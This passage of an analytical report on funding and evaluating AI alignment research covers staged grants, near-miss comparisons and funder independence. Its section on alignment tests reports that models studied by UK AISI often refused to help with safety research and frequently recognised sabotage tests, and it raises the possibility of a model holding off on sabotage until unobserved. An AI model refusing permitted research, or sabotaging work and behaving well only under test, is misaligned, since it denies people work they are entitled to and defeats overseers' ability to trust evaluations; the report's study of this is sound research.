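The split has an expected value of 0.39, compared with 0.46 for the programme, so on these assumptions a funder who trusts the probabilities has no reason to choose the split. The case for splitting is stronger if returns diminish. If half the money buys 70% of an option's effect, both good and bad, an equal split is worth 0.56. The case can also be weaker, because a team that needs £15 million to do anything useful will waste £7.7 million.

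A funder's choice also depends on what other funders do. If several foundations already pay for testing, a government that wants a balanced national portfolio may need to put all of its own money into research.

Paying in stages looks better than splitting. The programme lasts five years and costs £4 million a year. Suppose the funder pays for one year, then learns which scenario it is in and moves the remaining £16 million to the best option for that scenario. If side effects are small, the programme continues and removes the full 0.9 basis points. If they are large, the result is:

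(0.2 × −0.5) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14

| Plan | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme, paid in full | 0.46 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Testing, paid in full | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Split between the two | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Programme, with a decisive review after one year | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Programme, with a decisive review after three years | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.18 |

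The advantage depends on learning early. A review after three years would have only slightly lower regret than testing, and a review after four years would have higher regret. A real review would also make mistakes, so these figures are the best that staging could achieve.

Staging has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Good researchers may not leave a permanent job for one year of guaranteed pay. If that made the programme about 30% less effective, staging would no longer have a higher expected value than paying in full. Staging also limits harm only when the harm grows with spending. If a single paper from the first year did all the damage, stopping the payments would not undo it, and the worst case would be −0.26 instead of 0.14. For that kind of risk, the funder needs to review results before publication.

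Staging is also better than waiting to learn which scenario holds. A funder that knew the scenario from the start could expect to remove 0.66 basis points, while the programme can be expected to remove 0.46 if it starts now. Waiting a year for that knowledge would therefore be worth it only if the delay reduced the effect by less than about 30%. The reduction depends on when the danger comes. As with the head start over other teams, a year's delay could lose none of the benefit or all of it, and would lose a fifth if the risk is spread evenly over years six to ten. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of their recommendations would not mature in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

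Governments could also slow AI down so that safety research has time to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines proposals that promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how long development is delayed. One proposed ceiling, from the AI Futures Project, is 1% a month for each company. (That would allow about 11% a year, while the invented funder's baseline is 5% over ten years.)

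The paper shows that a regulator can guarantee both promises only if it knows that safety research will achieve some minimum amount each month. Suppose that meeting the ceiling takes 12 units of safety knowledge, and that a company working only on safety produces between one and four units a month. The delay could then last from three months to a year. A regulator that promises a maximum of six months needs evidence that the company will produce at least two units a month. Without that evidence, it has to be ready to break one of the promises.

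That gives a public funder another reason to record how much its research achieves and how long it takes, even when the results are disappointing. The assessor of the invented programme recommends paying £4 million for the first year, with a review in the eleventh month. The funder needs evidence on side effects by then, so it has to plan how to collect that evidence before making the first payment.

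## Checking results afterwards and keeping the assessment independent

The review in the eleventh month can compare results with expectations only if someone wrote the expectations down. Open Philanthropy once tried to work out what difference one reviewer had made to an early round of AI grants. He had argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. For two of the others, the notes didn't show whether the panel had rejected them or the applicants had withdrawn.

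Before the first payment on the invented programme, the assessor fills in this record:

| What the assessor forecasts | Forecast | First check | The programme ends if the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days by which the research speeds up AI | 0.5 | February 2028 | Above 1.05 |
| Chance that developers adopt a method in time | 0.4 | March 2029 | Below 0.19 |
| Chance that researchers find a usable method | 0.2 | March 2030 | Below 0.095 |
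| Chance that the method works on the systems that matter | 0.25 | Each new generation of systems | Below 0.12 |

At each of these limits, the assessor's estimate of the net effect falls to zero if the other figures stay the same. If no developer has tried a prototype by the end of year two, the estimated chance of adoption would drop to 0.1, as agreed, and the programme would end unless another figure had improved.

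One project's outcome can't show whether a 20% forecast was good, since success and failure are both consistent with it. But a funder that forecasts a 20% chance of success for each of 60 projects should expect about 12 successes. If the projects succeed or fail independently, fewer than 6 or more than 18 successes would suggest that the forecasts were wrong.

The funder should also keep the scores of everyone it turned down, and ask all applicants for permission to contact them later.

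### Comparing winners with near misses

Applicants who score just above a funding line should be much like those who score just below it. If their results later differ, the grant is a likely cause. Researchers have used this comparison for years to study science funding, and their findings depend heavily on what they measure.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to one extra paper over the next five years, a 7% rise. An earlier version of the paper found that a postdoctoral fellowship also added about one paper, a 20% rise because junior researchers publish less.

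The effect on later funding can be much larger. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found that applicants who scored just above the funding line received more than twice as much funding over the following eight years as those just below it. The data came from a Dutch scheme for recent PhDs, which received just over 4,000 proposals between 2002 and 2008, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018). The comparison uses only the proposals near the line.

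*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers over the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. But a near miss also raised the chance of leaving the system permanently by about 12.6 percentage points.

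If the weaker rejected applicants were the ones who left, the rest would look better without having improved. Wang and colleagues therefore removed funded applicants with weak records until the same share of each group remained, and the rejected applicants still did better. That may not fully solve the problem. If rejected scientists apply again only when their recent papers are doing well, while funded scientists apply again regardless, the two groups would still differ even without the weakest funded ones. An evaluator should follow everyone who applied, including people who leave the field.

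### Could the Alignment Project detect an effect?

The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, which leaves 41 for comparison. By the usual statistical standards, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is:

2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57 standard deviations

For the difference to be clear, the average funded team would have to do better than about 71% of the unfunded ones. If developers tried the methods of 4 of the 41 unfunded teams, a clear difference would require them to try those of about 20 of the 60 funded teams.

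One round of this size could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the NIH study. If the standard deviation of the number of papers per team is as large as the average, which is a guess, it would take about 66 such rounds to detect a 7% rise and eight to detect a 20% rise.

The calculation is also optimistic because it counts all 41 unfunded teams as near misses. Some may have withdrawn or been much weaker than the funded teams. With only the 15 teams on each side of the funding cutoff, the smallest detectable difference rises to one standard deviation.

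Because AISI received more than 800 applications, it could instead compare teams on either side of the earlier cut, which produced the shortlist. But only 60 of the 101 shortlisted teams got any money, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Comparing all 101 with the 101 highest-ranked teams that missed the shortlist would detect an effect of the money only if it were at least 0.66 standard deviations.

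The difference would also shrink because AISI's staff helped all the shortlisted teams improve their plans, including those it later turned down, and because some of the rejected teams will find money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren think that funding from other sources helps to explain their small result. A funder should want to know about this, because if the rejected teams do the same research with someone else's money, the grant added little, even if the research was valuable.

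So a near-miss comparison of this one round could reveal a very large effect, but finding no effect would be only weak evidence that there was none. AISI could still learn from the 41 by pooling them with near misses from other funders. It could also ask outside experts to judge each team's work two years later without telling them which teams it had funded.

### Valuing old grants

Another approach is to ask people what a grant turned out to be worth. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six friends and colleagues who knew the field and whose judgement he trusted to compare nine grants (the write-up lists only eight), most of them between $100,000 and about $1.1 million.

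Each person was meant to value the grants in two ways. One was to compare pairs of grants. The other was to compare each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano. Sempere was surprised that a person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap.

The group then talked for an hour and estimated again. The ranges now mostly overlapped, but some were so wide that overlap was almost inevitable. For one grant, one person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, another's ran from −16 to 54, and the other four all fell between 20 and 233. The six ranges shared only the values from 48 to 54. The second person also thought the grant might have done harm, which is a serious disagreement despite the overlap.

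Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since people may agree because they have learned something or because of social pressure. He suggests having a separate group repeat the exercise. Many of the estimators thought that one grant accounted for most of the value, though they did not all choose the same one, and that several grants were close to worthless. One estimator attributed 71% of the total value to a grant for research on the politics of AI at Oxford by the group now called GovAI.

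For important decisions, Sempere prefers to estimate each step between a grant and its effect on risk. As a quick example, he gave a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind then does it. In that case, he supposed, GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. These figures give:

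0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0016, or 16 basis points

Sempere reported 8.1 basis points, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. He then replaced the single figures with ranges and reported 52 basis points, but the ranges he published average about 5, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. With both errors corrected, the estimate fell by about two-thirds, partly because he had also become less optimistic about the last step. He had concluded that using ranges raised it sixfold.

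GovAI would still look like a bargain at the price Sempere had in mind, at least $100 million per basis point. But errors of this size would reverse the decision on the invented programme. Readers can find these errors only because he published every input.

### How funders review themselves

Funders usually judge their past grants by listing the successes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* defends this on the grounds that a few large successes can pay for everything else. Its best example is the $143,000 that Manifund gave in 2023 to start Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its contribution, treated like shares in a company, would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on the whole regranting scheme.

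A large grant shows that another funder is confident in Resolution, but Resolution still has to do the research. Bol's results also suggest that early funding attracts later funding even when the applicants who received it were no better than those who didn't. If funders treat later grants from others as proof of success, a whole portfolio can look excellent before anyone has checked whether it reduced a risk.

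Manifund also counts the WMDP benchmark as a success because it became the standard test in its area, but doesn't subtract anything for the chance that the test serves as a guide to misuse, which the benchmark's creators warned about. Manifund publishes a list of all its grants, though, so an outsider could value the failures too.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, summarizes its biggest wins in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It says its health grants have saved over 100,000 lives. For AI, where nobody can count lives saved, it says it jumpstarted the field. Its main example is MATS, which grew from five fellows to groups of about 100. The chief executive discloses in a footnote that his wife now works at MATS. The disclosure is useful, and the connection is also a reason to have somebody else judge the grant.

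The same letter reports that technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving expects its wider spending on AI safety, security and training people for the field to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the lead investigator, and the funder approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in the post that moving money is not the goal, but it uses the totals as a proxy for how many good opportunities its staff are finding.

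Making grants quickly may be right if powerful AI is close, and funders can still check the results later. Sempere's exercise took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant. At that rate, reviewing 200 grants would take 520 to 980 hours, well under a year of one person's time. The results would be rough, but they would include grants that funders leave out of their annual letters.

### What to measure

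Since nobody can observe the fall in catastrophe risk, a later check has to rely on indicators. Each of the usual ones can mislead:

| Indicator | When results arrive | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | One to three years | Money buys papers whether or not they matter |
| Adoption by developers | Two years or more | The method may simply improve the product |
| Alignment tests | Weeks after a model is ready | The model may recognise the test |
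| Incidents | Unpredictable | Numbers also rise with more use and better detection |

Adoption is probably the best single indicator for the invented programme, because the method can't reduce risk unless developers use it. The evaluator should also ask developers why they adopted the method. Incidents are the indicator closest to real harm, but serious ones are too rare to judge one programme by.

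Alignment tests are appealing because they measure behaviour directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as reducing another model's tendency to preserve itself. A second AI system played the user and invented the results of the assistant's actions.

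The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, and people who read a sample of these judged all of them to be false alarms.

But the models often suspected a test. With its reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not see its full reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell AISI's simulation from real use. They could tell much more reliably on the sabotage tasks, often because the stakes were suspiciously high. A more realistic simulation may not fix this problem.

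Suppose a model sabotages 2% of the research tasks it believes are real, and none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 300 tests, the chance that they reveal no sabotage is 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance is 55%, so a clean result would provide very little evidence about how the model behaves in real use.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might hold off on sabotage until it is confident that nobody will catch it. They also found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. Sonnet 4.5 even declined to format some text about the study's own scenarios. Open refusals aren't sabotage, so the sabotage rate doesn't measure them, but they could still slow down alignment work.

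An evaluator who uses such tests should report how often the model recognised that it was being tested, alongside the score. If a funded method reduces bad behaviour but also makes the model recognise tests more often, the model may only have learned to behave well when it detects a test. The evaluator should also keep some tests secret from the grant holders, who could otherwise train on them.

### Money from the companies

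AISI tests models made by companies that also pay into its grant fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million available. Amazon's cloud business offers up to £5 million of computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute, but the government's announcements don't give the amounts.

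The grants allow more research than the public money alone would fund, and the credits pay for experiments that few universities could afford. Companies may also take more notice of results they have helped fund, which matters because the theory of change depends on developers acting on them. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese says that no single organisation will solve the hardest problems and that independent teams need to test different approaches.

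The fund could gradually avoid what its backers would dislike, and this is a bigger risk than a company dictating a result. It might prefer methods that make products more reliable over research that could justify delaying a release. It might also accept a backer's word that a method is in use. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But individual funders in the coalition can apply their own criteria, and neither announcement describes any limit on their influence.

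AISI relies on companies for access to their models, so refusing their money would not make it fully independent. In the sabotage study, it had the access it needed to see the Anthropic models' full reasoning, but it did not have that access for GPT-5. A tester that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism of the company that provides it.

The government has its own interest in AI adoption. In the announcement about OpenAI and Microsoft, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says that trust is one of the biggest barriers to adoption and that alignment research tackles it. If Nielsen is right that alignment research does harm by making AI more acceptable, the government is counting that harm as a benefit. An evaluator who reports to that minister may find it awkward to point this out.

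The field is also small, so an evaluator from inside it will often be judging a former colleague or a future employer. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when the fund began and now leads Resolution. The fund's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. None of these ties is improper, and money from outside the AI companies probably makes it easier to investigate them.

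The most useful safeguard is to separate the people who choose the grants from those who evaluate the results. A public auditor or another body outside the programme should appoint the evaluator, fix the fee before any results arrive and guarantee the evaluator's right to publish. Economists who study science funding could run the near-miss comparison, with alignment researchers advising on technical questions. Companies could pay into a common pool but have no say over individual grants or publications. The fund should refuse money from any company that won't accept those terms.

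Publishing the inputs and calculations lets outsiders catch mistakes like Sempere's. Few people will check them unpaid, so the funder should pay critics, including some who doubt that the programme should exist. Each critic should get the same fee whatever they conclude, plus a bonus for each confirmed error, whether it made the programme look better or worse. Otherwise critics have a reason to look only for faults in the programme.

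For the invented programme, the assessor sets aside £400,000, or 2% of the budget, for an outside evaluator and two critics. If this reduces the programme's effects by the same 2%, the estimated net benefit of 0.18 basis points falls by less than 0.004 basis points. The critics receive the dated record and the calculations before the first payment, when their objections can still change the plan.
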